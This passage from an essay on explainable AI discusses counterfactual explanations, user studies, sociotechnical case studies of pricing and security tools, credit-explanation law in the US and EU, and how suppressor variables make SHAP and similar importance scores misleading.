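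Their example is an applicant whose bank refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 a year, but would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led a model to return score p, and other values that would have led it to return score p′ if everything else had stayed the same.

Wachter and colleagues compare asking what a model's score depends on to asking what a person's belief depends on. A woman might trust a man because he is a Capricorn. It is then true that she wouldn't trust him if he weren't a Capricorn, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Likewise, a bank can say what its model's score depends on without knowing what causes people to default.

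Usually many changes would reverse a decision, and Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest as the ideal. A computer can look for it by choosing altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the person's real inputs and y′ the score she wanted. The first term is large if the altered inputs miss that score, and the program raises λ until they come close enough. The second term is the distance between the real inputs and the altered ones. A common choice is

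d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

where sₖ measures how widely feature k varies in the training data. Dividing by it lets the program compare dollars of income with, say, years at an address. Adding up absolute changes also tends to favour explanations that alter only a few features.

An income of about $52,000 would bring Ines under the bank's limit, as would the card balance of about $2,600 mentioned earlier. If spread is measured by standard deviation, the income change has a distance of 0.5 and the balance change 0.8 (on the logarithmic scale the model uses), so the formula selects the income change. But Ines might well find it easier to pay off $3,650 than to get an $11,000 raise.

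Wachter and colleagues anticipated this, saying that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one, and that the choice should consider which features a person can change. Yes/no inputs cause another problem, because a program that adjusts every input as a continuous number could set "region is north" to 0.4, which describes nobody. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, discuss such invalid cases and look for counterfactuals that use categories people recognise.

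### Do people learn more from categories?

Researchers have proposed over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but a review of 117 papers, cited by Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) in *Features of Explainability*, found that only 21% included any user testing. In their own experiment, 127 people recruited online saw details of drinkers and predicted whether an app would put each one over the legal limit for driving. The app used three continuous features (units of alcohol, body weight and length of the drinking session) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty).

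In the training phase, each person made 40 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 5 would have kept John under the limit. A second group got a cause ("because he drank 5 units"), and a control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanation, and then rated their satisfaction and trust.

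| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual (41 people) | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause (43 people) | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only (43 people) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so nobody became very good at predicting. The counterfactual group predicted better than the control group, but not significantly better than the group that saw causes. Yet it was clearly more satisfied and more trusting than the group that saw causes. People may therefore like counterfactuals more than the gain in understanding justifies.

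Accuracy on the categorical features rose between training and testing, by about 0.5 standard deviations for gender and 0.4 for stomach-fullness. It didn't change significantly for the three continuous features. In the test, people did better on gender than on any other feature.

But this improvement did not depend on which explanation people had seen. Warren and colleagues attribute it to practice with the features. They also suggest that the number of values a feature can take may matter more than its type. In the test materials, drinking time had 60 values and weight had 36, while the two categorical features had two each.

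The choice of cases offers another reason. The gender questions used only people whose result would flip if their gender changed. The app's formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than otherwise identical men, so every woman in those cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. Anyone who noticed this pattern could answer all the gender questions correctly. The continuous features had no such rule, because the deciding weight or number of drinks depended on everything else about the person. The experiment shows that people pick up a simple yes/no pattern faster than a shifting threshold, but not that they would learn more about a lender's model from an explanation that used categories.

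Later experiments have mostly found the same gap between how much people like an explanation and how much it helps them understand. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports two studies, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 people, who found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations. They predicted the AI's decisions no better with counterfactuals, but made better decisions of their own. Whether a counterfactual describes a better or a worse result may also matter. In an interview published as AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl discusses a game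 in which counterfactuals describing a better result helped players more.

Warren and colleagues suggest that "change your credit score from bad to good" may be easier to understand than "from 3.4 to 4.6". That fits fuzzy-trace theory, since "good" is a gist. But if the bank told Ines only to bring her balance down from "high" to "moderate", she might stop at $3,000 and be refused again, so she needs to be told the figure of $2,600.

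### Changing a feature and changing a life

Even an exact figure may not tell her what to do. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactuals and American refusal notices both single out a few features and withhold the rest, and that they are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

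The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Balance, $2,600" is a number in the bank's records, and Ines could reach that balance by spending less, emptying her savings or moving the debt somewhere the bank doesn't look. A raise might require a new job in another region, which would change a second feature. The formula's distance also treats a change of one standard deviation in income as equal to a change of one standard deviation in debt, though the training data contain nothing about how hard either change would be for her.

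The advice also assumes that the features matter only to this decision. If Ines empties her savings to pay off the card, she may get the loan and then lose a flat because her landlord wants to see savings. Another assumption is that the model stays the same. Paying off $3,650 might take her a year, and by then the bank could have retrained its model or lowered its limit to 20%. Barocas and colleagues add that the model has to be monotonic, meaning that improving a feature further never hurts the applicant. Otherwise, paying the card down to zero might make her look like someone with no record of using credit.

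Wachter and colleagues have a partial reply, since they had already recommended offering a range of counterfactuals and combining changes that go together, such as a higher income with a change of career. They also claimed only to describe what would be needed under the current model. Later search methods are designed to produce more practical counterfactuals. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) found that people judged counterfactuals from a method with several objectives more practical than those from the original method. This is encouraging, though people may be unable to carry out advice they judged practical.

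To give Ines better advice, the bank has to ask about her family, health and savings, or make assumptions about them, because it can't otherwise tell which changes are open to her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, since these explanations are supposed to respect her autonomy. They also describe a tension between giving useful explanations and keeping the model secret, because each extra counterfactual reveals a little more of the model. A bank could deal more simply with the problem of changing models by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period.

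### Choosing causes to suit the listener

Those who put faithfulness first worry instead that an explainer who is free to choose among causes might choose the ones her audience will like. Miller himself allows that if the aim is to win someone's trust, it could be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing". Zachary Lipton had already warned against this. An applicant has good reason to object too, because she wants to understand the decision, while the bank wants her to accept it.

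The rest of Miller's account doesn't depend on that remark. He distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision was good but may not describe how anyone reached it. He also points out that a contrastive answer can be complete without covering every cause. "Your neighbour earns more" leaves out most of the bank's model but includes everything that separates the two applications. Another advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the model can check them. An auditor can enter a balance of $2,600 and see whether the bank would have approved the loan.

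Such a check catches false statements but not selective ones. Suppose another northern applicant, Tomas, has a predicted risk of 27%. Without the 0.2 that the model adds for living in the north, his risk would be 23%, and he would get the loan. He would also get it if his card balance were about a fifth smaller. The bank can truthfully tell him about the balance and never mention the region, and it could do the same for every northerner in his position. Barocas and colleagues call this the unchecked power that such explanations give decision makers.

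A fixed rule for choosing counterfactuals, set before the bank sees the application, would limit that power. Letting the applicant choose the contrast would limit it further. If Tomas asks whether he would have got the loan in the south, the bank can run the model again and must either tell him yes or lie. But he would first have to suspect that his region mattered, and he would need someone at the bank to ask.

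## The view that explanations fail because of the setting in which they are used

Whether Tomas finds anyone at the bank to ask depends on how the bank organises its staff, and a better way of choosing counterfactuals won't change that. The loan officer may not know which model produced his score. If she does, she may not have permission to rerun it with a different region, or her manager may discourage such requests. On the sociotechnical view, many explanations fail for reasons like these, including some whose features were clear.

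A sociotechnical system consists of people, the organisation they work in and the machines they use. Mark Ackerman, who studied software for people working in groups, argued in 2000 that such systems have a gap between what designers know they must support socially and what they can support technically. Social life is fluid. A loan officer might ask a colleague for a quick opinion on a doubtful case and say things aloud that she would never put in writing. Software handles such nuance badly because somebody has to decide in advance what it will accept. People's needs also keep changing after the developers have finished, so Ackerman didn't expect anyone to close the gap permanently.

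Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, apply Ackerman's idea to explanations. They want to chart the gap rather than fill it, and they compare it to a canyon whose narrow places builders must find before choosing where to put a bridge. Ackerman had suggested two kinds of partial remedy. "First-order approximations" change the system to solve part of a problem, with known drawbacks. "Palliatives" leave the system unchanged and focus on the people around it, through training or new policies.

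### A pricing tool that sellers ignored

Their main case comes from a large technology company they call SalesCorp. It spent $5 million on Kuro, a system that recommended prices to its sales staff. A typical sale of hardware, software or cloud services to another company was worth between $500,000 and $2 million. The right price depended on things like the client's size, its past budget and how long it had been a customer. Asking too much could lose SalesCorp the sale and years of later business.

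Kuro was 90% accurate, and next to each price it showed the three features that had counted most and a confidence figure from 0 to 100%. But only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those, or one in 500 of all the sellers, found it useful.

SalesCorp brought in one of the researchers, who spent a year on the problem. In two workshops, engineers, product managers, data scientists and other staff worked out what a team would need to know about such a system. They started with 19 topics, which they decided were too many to be practical, and cut them to six. The examples in the last column apply these topics to Ines's bank.

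| Side | Topic | What to find out | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Data | Where the data came from and what they leave out | Why the form has no box for rent payments |
| Technical | Model | What the model can and can't do | Whether it works for people who have never had a card |
| Technical | Explanations | Which questions they can answer | Whether they can compare Ines with her neighbour |
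| Social | Trust | How far users rely on the system | Whether new loan officers ever disagree with a score |
| Social | Actionability | What users need before they can act on an explanation | Which evidence may outweigh a high score |
| Social | Values | Where the organisation's incentives conflict with its staff's | What happens to an officer whose approved loan goes bad |

The researchers had prepared a questionnaire for each topic, but the staff objected to new paperwork, so the team adapted forms for describing data and models instead. SalesCorp's engineers already filled in some of these forms. Some entries stayed blank because outside vendors had supplied part of Kuro and hadn't disclosed how that part worked. Ehsan and colleagues found the blanks useful too, because they reminded the team of what it didn't know.

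The researchers also used interviews and group exercises to find out why so few sellers used Kuro. Junior sellers saw the expensive system as "godlike" and didn't feel entitled to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Senior sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. One seller had no idea what to do with the numbers and asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" Sellers who wanted to override Kuro's price faced audits and had to refer the matter to their superiors, and new staff didn't know how large a change the company would accept. The designers had also imagined a seller working alone with Kuro, but a team of about five usually served each client and walked over to one another for advice.

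The sellers whom Ehsan and colleagues quote wanted to know what their coworkers had done with Kuro's recommendations. A junior seller, for example, wanted to see whether a senior one had accepted a price, and why. None of the quoted sellers complains that a feature was badly worded, and better labels on the three features would not have given the junior seller the information she wanted.

As a simple first remedy, the researchers asked sellers to pin a shared spreadsheet in their chat channel. For each borderline recommendation, sellers entered its ID, whether they had accepted it, and a reason about as long as a tweet. (An invented example is "rejected, client's budget is frozen until April".) Within a week the spreadsheet had over 400 entries, and sellers had started adding "+1" to comments they found useful. Engagement with Kuro rose from 10% to 42%. The team then built the same information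 into Kuro, beside the price and the technical explanation, and engagement reached 87%.

Sellers also said they understood Kuro better. Ehsan and colleagues don't report whether the sellers set better prices, which is presumably what SalesCorp had paid for. If Kuro was wrong about one price in ten, a seller who went from ignoring it to always following it would have adopted its mistakes along with its good advice.

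### Who did what, when and why

The information added to Kuro is an example of social transparency, an idea Ehsan introduced with other colleagues in 2021. It means showing users who else did what with the system's output, when and why. This context can help a user judge the technology, make her own decision and learn what her organisation considers acceptable.

Ehsan and colleagues used the idea again at a cybersecurity company they call SecureCorp. The company had spent $10 million on Atlas, a system that helped analysts find firewall ports that people had forgotten to close. Atlas was 92% accurate, but under 2% of the workforce used it. The researchers spent two weeks shadowing ten analysts and kept hearing about Julie, whom the company had fired after she followed a mistaken recommendation to close some ports. Another analyst asked, "So why should I trust something that has no skin in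 the game?"

The analysts helped design the record of past decisions that appeared beside each explanation. The third column shows how a bank might adapt it for the officer handling Ines's application.

| | Atlas | An invented entry at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | The colleague's years of experience, but no name | Loan officer, 12 years' experience |
| What | Accepted or rejected, and whether the threat went away | Approved despite a predicted risk of 31%; the borrower repaid |
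| When | The date, and when the company last updated the data | March, before the bank retrained the model |
| Why | A short reason in a standard form | Ten years of rent receipts |

The last entry would matter to Ines, whose ten years of rent payments are not among the model's features. A feature that makes sense to users can still affect the decision through a colleague's note, even though the model doesn't use it.

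Such notes can also spread bad habits. If earlier officers treated northerners more harshly than the model recommended, a new officer might copy their decisions after reading an experienced colleague's reasons for them. The Atlas design offers some protection because it records how each decision turned out. This protection is weaker in lending, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

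In a third project, clinicians tried a prototype that looked for signs of mental illness in Facebook posts that patients had agreed to share. A therapist who saw symptoms getting worse would want to know whether the psychiatrist had seen the same trend and, if so, why he had set it aside. The clinicians also worried that patients would post less, or more carefully, once they knew who was reading. The setting would then change the features themselves, and a fall in late-night posts could mean either that a patient was sleeping better or that she had started hiding her bad nights.

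In the sales and cybersecurity cases, the system's users and developers worked for the same organisation, which Ehsan and colleagues list as a limitation. The loan officer could read her colleagues' notes, but Ines would need a legal right to information, or the bank's goodwill, to see them.

### Failures of the system and failures in its reception

A record of colleagues' decisions won't help if the explanation itself is defective. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) offer a typology to help developers find where a failure began. They think an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly.

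Their main division is between failures that come from the system and failures that come from the inferences each user makes. They describe these system failures:

- Misleading explanations: the prediction is wrong, or the explanation doesn't match what the model computed. A user may accept it without noticing anything amiss.
- Competing explanations: parts of the same explanation seem to contradict each other. For example, a letter might tell an applicant that her long credit history helped her and that the age of her oldest account hurt her.
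- Unstable explanations: similar applicants with similar outcomes get different reasons. Even the same applicant can get different reasons if the bank runs LIME twice, because LIME makes its altered copies at random.
- Incompatible explanations: two methods, such as LIME and SHAP, give different reasons for the same prediction. Both may be faithful, because they rest on different assumptions.

An explanation can fail in reception even when the system works as intended. It may not meet a user's needs, may clash with what she already believes, or may lead her to a conclusion it doesn't support. Ines would draw an unsupported conclusion if she took a Shapley value of 13 to mean that earning more could lower her risk by 13 points.

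The two categories overlap. Suppose Ines and a friend have nearly the same income and debts but get letters with different reasons. The explanation method may be unreliable, or the model's behaviour may change sharply between their two cases, so that faithful explanations have to differ. Ines may also judge similarity between applicants differently from how the model measures it. Bove and colleagues warn that users may take the inconsistency as proof of unfairness, and note that an organisation with something to hide can pick whichever of several incompatible explanations suits it best.

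Bove and colleagues want developers to check faithfulness first, partly because they consider it a purely technical task that doesn't require users. This is probably too simple, because Shanklin and colleagues showed that sensible measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and developers can't choose between the measures without knowing what users want to do with the explanations. Bove and colleagues also treat gradient-based methods that follow a fixed formula as faithful by design. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which also follows a fixed formula, hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

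The typology also covers only part of what went wrong with Kuro. It covers the case of the seller who asked what the confidence figure referred to, since the explanation didn't meet her needs. The audits fit neither category, because they were neither a fault in the model nor a seller's mistaken inference. Bove and colleagues divide the explanation process into a system and its users, with no separate category for the organisation.

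### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

An applicant can also understand an explanation fully and still be unable to judge the decision. Ines can follow the rule that adds 0.2 for living in the north, but she can't see why it should hold. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the rule is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. The child-welfare screener who puzzled over missing birth dates had a similar problem.

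Disclosure can help with an inscrutable model. A regulator can order a lender to publish its rules, and developers can replace a huge model with a smaller one or describe how it behaves for applicants similar to a given one. These measures help people learn more about what the rule is but not why it holds, so a nonintuitive rule remains as puzzling as before.

People often overlook this because they fill in the reason themselves. Someone who reads that Ines's low income counted against her will think that people with little money to spare miss payments. That reader can then decide whether refusing a loan on that basis is fair, although the bank never said why income matters. Selbst and Barocas argue that people rely on this kind of intuition to judge from how a model works whether its decisions are justified. Intuition offers little help in explaining why region matters. It can also supply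 a wrong reason, and a reader who confidently accepts one may be worse off than a reader who is puzzled.

This is why they want records of how developers built the model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and why. The bank's records might show that northern branches lent carelessly during the years the data cover, so the 0.2 would partly reflect the bank's own conduct. Or the records might show only that adding region improved the test score. Even that would help a regulator, who could then ask whether the bank should use a feature whose effect it can't explain.

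### American law after the withdrawn circulars

Selbst and Barocas used American credit law and European data protection law as examples of rules that rely on explanation. Both laws have changed since 2018, but neither clearly requires a lender to explain why a feature predicts default.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular confirming that this applies to lenders who use complex algorithms. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the circular covered even models so opaque that the lender can't accurately identify the reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately describe why the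 model had refused someone.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's official statement of how that duty applies to complex models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), another law firm's note, advises companies that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance, and that enforcement and private lawsuits will continue.

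The duty to give reasons was limited even while the circulars were in force, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender could meet the duty by accurately naming region as a reason, even if no one at the bank knew why northerners default more often.

### "Meaningful information" in European law

The EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

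The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit, and told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The company disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to another court. That court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

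- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to release a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation. The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that much.

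The Court answered that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be both faithful to what was done with her data and usable by her. The Court held that a company can't meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

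The Court of Justice of the European Union, which found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR in 2025, also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, when they argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation.

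The judgment would help Tomas more than American law does. The bank could not tell him only about his card balance, because he has to be able to understand which of his personal data the system used, including his region. It would not necessarily have to tell him why region predicts default. Under the guidelines that the Court cites, a company should give the rationale behind a decision "or the criteria relied on", so the bank could apparently give only the criteria. The right is also generally understood to cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so it might not apply if the bank's officers really weigh the score before deciding.

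### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, says the article gives a person the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the main elements of the decision and the system's part in reaching it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

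This right is closer to the sociotechnical view than the other two because it requires an account of the system's part in the decision. Ines could ask whether the 25% limit was final or whether an officer could have approved her anyway. The organisation that used the system must answer her, even if another company built it. SalesCorp and SecureCorp would both have found that difficult, since vendors had supplied parts of Kuro and all of the Atlas model. The guide advises companies to secure the necessary information in their contracts with vendors.

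It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk will apply to uses such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027.

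Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The timeline lists no separate delay for Article 86, so it seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as one until the classification rules apply. An applicant would be wise not to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Testing the account

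It is hard to tell whether the sociotechnical account is right. Kuro's rise to 87% comes from a single company, and there was no comparison group of sellers who worked without their colleagues' notes. The researchers were also present throughout the year, and people may use a tool more when they can see that their employer is trying to find out why they don't use it.

The SecureCorp result is harder still to interpret. Engagement with Atlas rose from 2% to 93% within a month of the changes and averaged 94% over the next four months. But besides adding the record of past decisions, the company had renegotiated liability with the vendor and changed its training so that what happened to Julie wouldn't happen to new analysts. An analyst who no longer expects to lose her job over the software's mistakes has a good reason to use it, whatever appears beside the recommendation. If that explains the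 rise, the result supports the view that the setting matters, but it is much weaker evidence for social transparency in particular.

The account can also accommodate almost any result. It can attribute a successful change to a narrow gap and a failed one to a gap that was wider than anyone thought. Ehsan and colleagues say their method is meant to generate ideas rather than prescribe a path, and they expect different organisations to work through the topics in different orders. They asked 23 people about it in a two-day workshop. The participants praised it for exposing blind spots and improving relations between departments, but they worried about who would be responsible for each topic, and one feared that the departments would be "playing hot potato". Their praise shows only that they found the exercise useful.

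Defenders of the account can reply that its particular claims are testable even if the general idea of a gap is not. SalesCorp could assign its sales teams at random to one of four versions of Kuro:

| Version | Three top features | Colleagues' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

It could then compare the prices they set and how often they rejected Kuro's mistakes. If teams did as well with version 3 as with version 4, the list of features would not be helping them. If version 4 led more sellers to accept bad prices, the higher engagement would have been a poor measure of success.

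The spreadsheet came closest to such a test. Sellers started using it before anyone changed Kuro, and engagement still rose from 10% to 42%. That is reasonable evidence that missing context had kept some sellers away, though it doesn't show that they priced any better. The original failure is also visible without a comparison group, since nine in ten sellers at SalesCorp ignored an accurate model that displayed its most important features.

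### Context around an unfaithful explanation

Those who put faithfulness first worry instead that colleagues' comments can make a false explanation more convincing. Suppose Kuro said it had relied on a client's size when it had really relied on the client's region. A senior seller might accept the price and write "fair for a company this big", and five colleagues might add "+1". The juniors would then have more reason to believe the false explanation.

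This could happen without anyone noticing. SecureCorp could not see inside the vendor's model, so it used a post-hoc method that needs only inputs and outputs. Such a method can be faithful, as LIME was in Ribeiro and colleagues' test with product reviews, but someone has to check. Ehsan and colleagues report no faithfulness test results for either company, although the engineers discussed how the explanations worked and where they fell short.

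One reply is that context can expose errors. The Atlas record shows whether a threat went away after an analyst accepted a recommendation, so her colleagues would notice a run of bad outcomes. This helps them catch bad predictions but is much less useful for catching false explanations. If a model recommends the right price but the screen lists the wrong reasons for it, the outcome would still look like a success.

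A better reply is that the sellers wanted an explanation of more than the model. Prices at SalesCorp came from the Kuro model, a team of sellers and the company's rules about overriding the model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of Kuro would have left out the team and the rules, which may matter more to a seller deciding whether to accept a price.

That reply is less useful to someone who wants to challenge what the model did. CK could have learned everything about how the phone company used credit scores and still not known how facts with "equal weighting" and an apparently very good score had led to a refusal. The Court of Justice told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the result that was actually used against her.

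## Does an importance score mean what its readers think it means?

Even if Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a correct Shapley value for every fact behind her score, she would still have had to work out what the values meant. People with far more training often get this wrong.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Both methods explain a model's predictions, but about 42.5% of the papers treated the results as evidence about the data. One paper, for example, used SHAP scores to identify which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to find what satisfies hotel guests. A high score for breakfast would show that the model's prediction of satisfaction depends on breakfast, but not that a better breakfast would make guests more satisfied.

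Data scientists make similar mistakes with their own tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use SHAP and a program for additive models, the kind Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 try to find such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reports that many participants in that study didn't accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

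Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork in a company where managers called a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuitions. Other features didn't match, but a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know, so the mismatches didn't count against the model.

Readers who treat importance scores as facts about the world are sometimes right. Wang and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome, trained models on it, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and ranking of the effects. The scores often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong, even for models that predicted well. Correlation between features was the biggest source of error. A researcher with real data doesn't know the true effects, so she can't easily tell whether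 her scores are badly wrong. Wang and colleagues consider the scores acceptable for proposing a hypothesis, but not for confirming it.

### The drift sensor

An invented example shows how a correct score can mislead. A factory pump has two sensors. The first sensor's reading is the sum of a fault signal (3 in a failing pump, 1 in a healthy one) and drift, an error that the electronics add as they warm up. The second sensor's reading is only the drift.

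| Pump | First sensor | Drift sensor | First minus drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing, drift of 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Failing, no drift | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Healthy, drift of 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, no drift | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the first sensor reads 3, the pump could be failing or healthy. The drift sensor is useless by itself, because it reads 2 or 0 equally often in failing and healthy pumps. But a model that subtracts the drift sensor's reading from the first sensor's is right every time. It gives the first sensor a weight of +1 and the drift sensor a weight of −1, although drift has nothing to do with whether a pump is failing.

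The drift reading is a suppressor variable, because it improves prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

The drift sensor's SHAP scores are even more misleading than its weight. In a linear model, the usual version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the reading minus its average, which here is 3 for the first sensor and 1 for the drift sensor. For the failing pump without drift, the first sensor gets 1 × (3 − 3) = 0 and the drift sensor gets −1 × (0 − 1) = +1. An engineer who saw these scores would probably think the drift sensor had detected the fault.

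*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the marker doctors use to detect it has a different normal level in each sex. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the patient's measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the result may wrongly conclude that sex affects who gets the disease.

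Ines's bank could have the same problem. Suppose everyone's card balance rises in December, but people who apply then are no more or less likely to default. The model would predict default more accurately if it discounted December balances, so "applied in December" would get a negative weight. Ines might infer that the bank considers December applicants more reliable. If she followed a counterfactual explanation and applied in December, she might get the loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it.

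### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what popular methods do in a more general version of the sensor problem. The noise in the two features has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s₁ and s₂. In the best linear model, the weights have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

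If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in the informative feature has three times the standard deviation of the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Keeping only the features with the highest scores would therefore not remove the suppressor.

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, counterfactual explanations and two common versions of SHAP all assign the suppressor some importance. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. Tests that check an explanation's faithfulness by removing features have the same weakness. The model makes more mistakes without the drift reading, so an explanation that ranked the drift sensor highly would pass.

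A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero, because they use the data as well as the model. One, called Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Across the four pumps, the covariance is 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the drift sensor. Another method averages the model's output over cases with the same value of the feature. That average is 2 whether the drift sensor reads 2 or 0, so the drift sensor again scores zero.

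Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want to require that explanation methods give importance only to features that are statistically related to the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary, though not sufficient, for finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world.

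The requirement is too strict for features that matter only in combination. For example, an alarm might sound when exactly one of two switches is on, with each switch on half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch alone doesn't help you predict whether the alarm is sounding, so a method that meets the requirement would have to score both switches at zero. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem and say that future work needs clear definitions of importance for more complex ones.

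### Right about the model

People who put faithfulness first can reply that the scores are right about the model. The model does subtract the drift reading, and its predictions would get worse if someone unplugged the sensor. The engineer's mistake was to treat a score about the model as a claim about the pump. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its relation to the outcome, and they agree that a suppressor influences the model.

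The reply seems correct, but accepting it means giving up much of what people hoped to do with importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a doctor to check the symptoms behind a flu prediction against her own knowledge and decide whether to trust it. She knows which symptoms go with flu, so if a model uses a patient's sex only to correct a marker, she may think the feature is irrelevant and reject a good model. She can't tell from the score whether the feature is a harmless correction or an accidental clue like the snow behind the wolves.

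Readable models have the same problem. The formula "first reading minus second reading" is as short as Rudin could want, but readers can still make the same mistake about its −1. Haufe and colleagues raise this objection to linear and additive models in general, because readers can't safely interpret the weights without knowing how the features are related in the data.

Misreading importance scores can also mislead audits for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test underrates women by five points, and the employer's model adds five points to their scores. An auditor would see from a list of weights that the model uses sex, but not that it does so only to correct the test's bias. The auditor would need to know this to properly ask whether the law allows the correction.

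### What replaces a missing feature

Shapley values raise further difficulties because someone has to choose stand-in values for the features treated as unknown, as in the removal tests. Kumar and colleagues compare two common choices and find serious problems with both.

The "interventional" choice fills in the missing features with other people's values, whether or not those values fit the known features. Suppose the bank's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP may combine Ines's income and debt with someone else's ratio, which describes an applicant who can't exist. The training data contained no such applicant, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, but it still affects Ines's scores.

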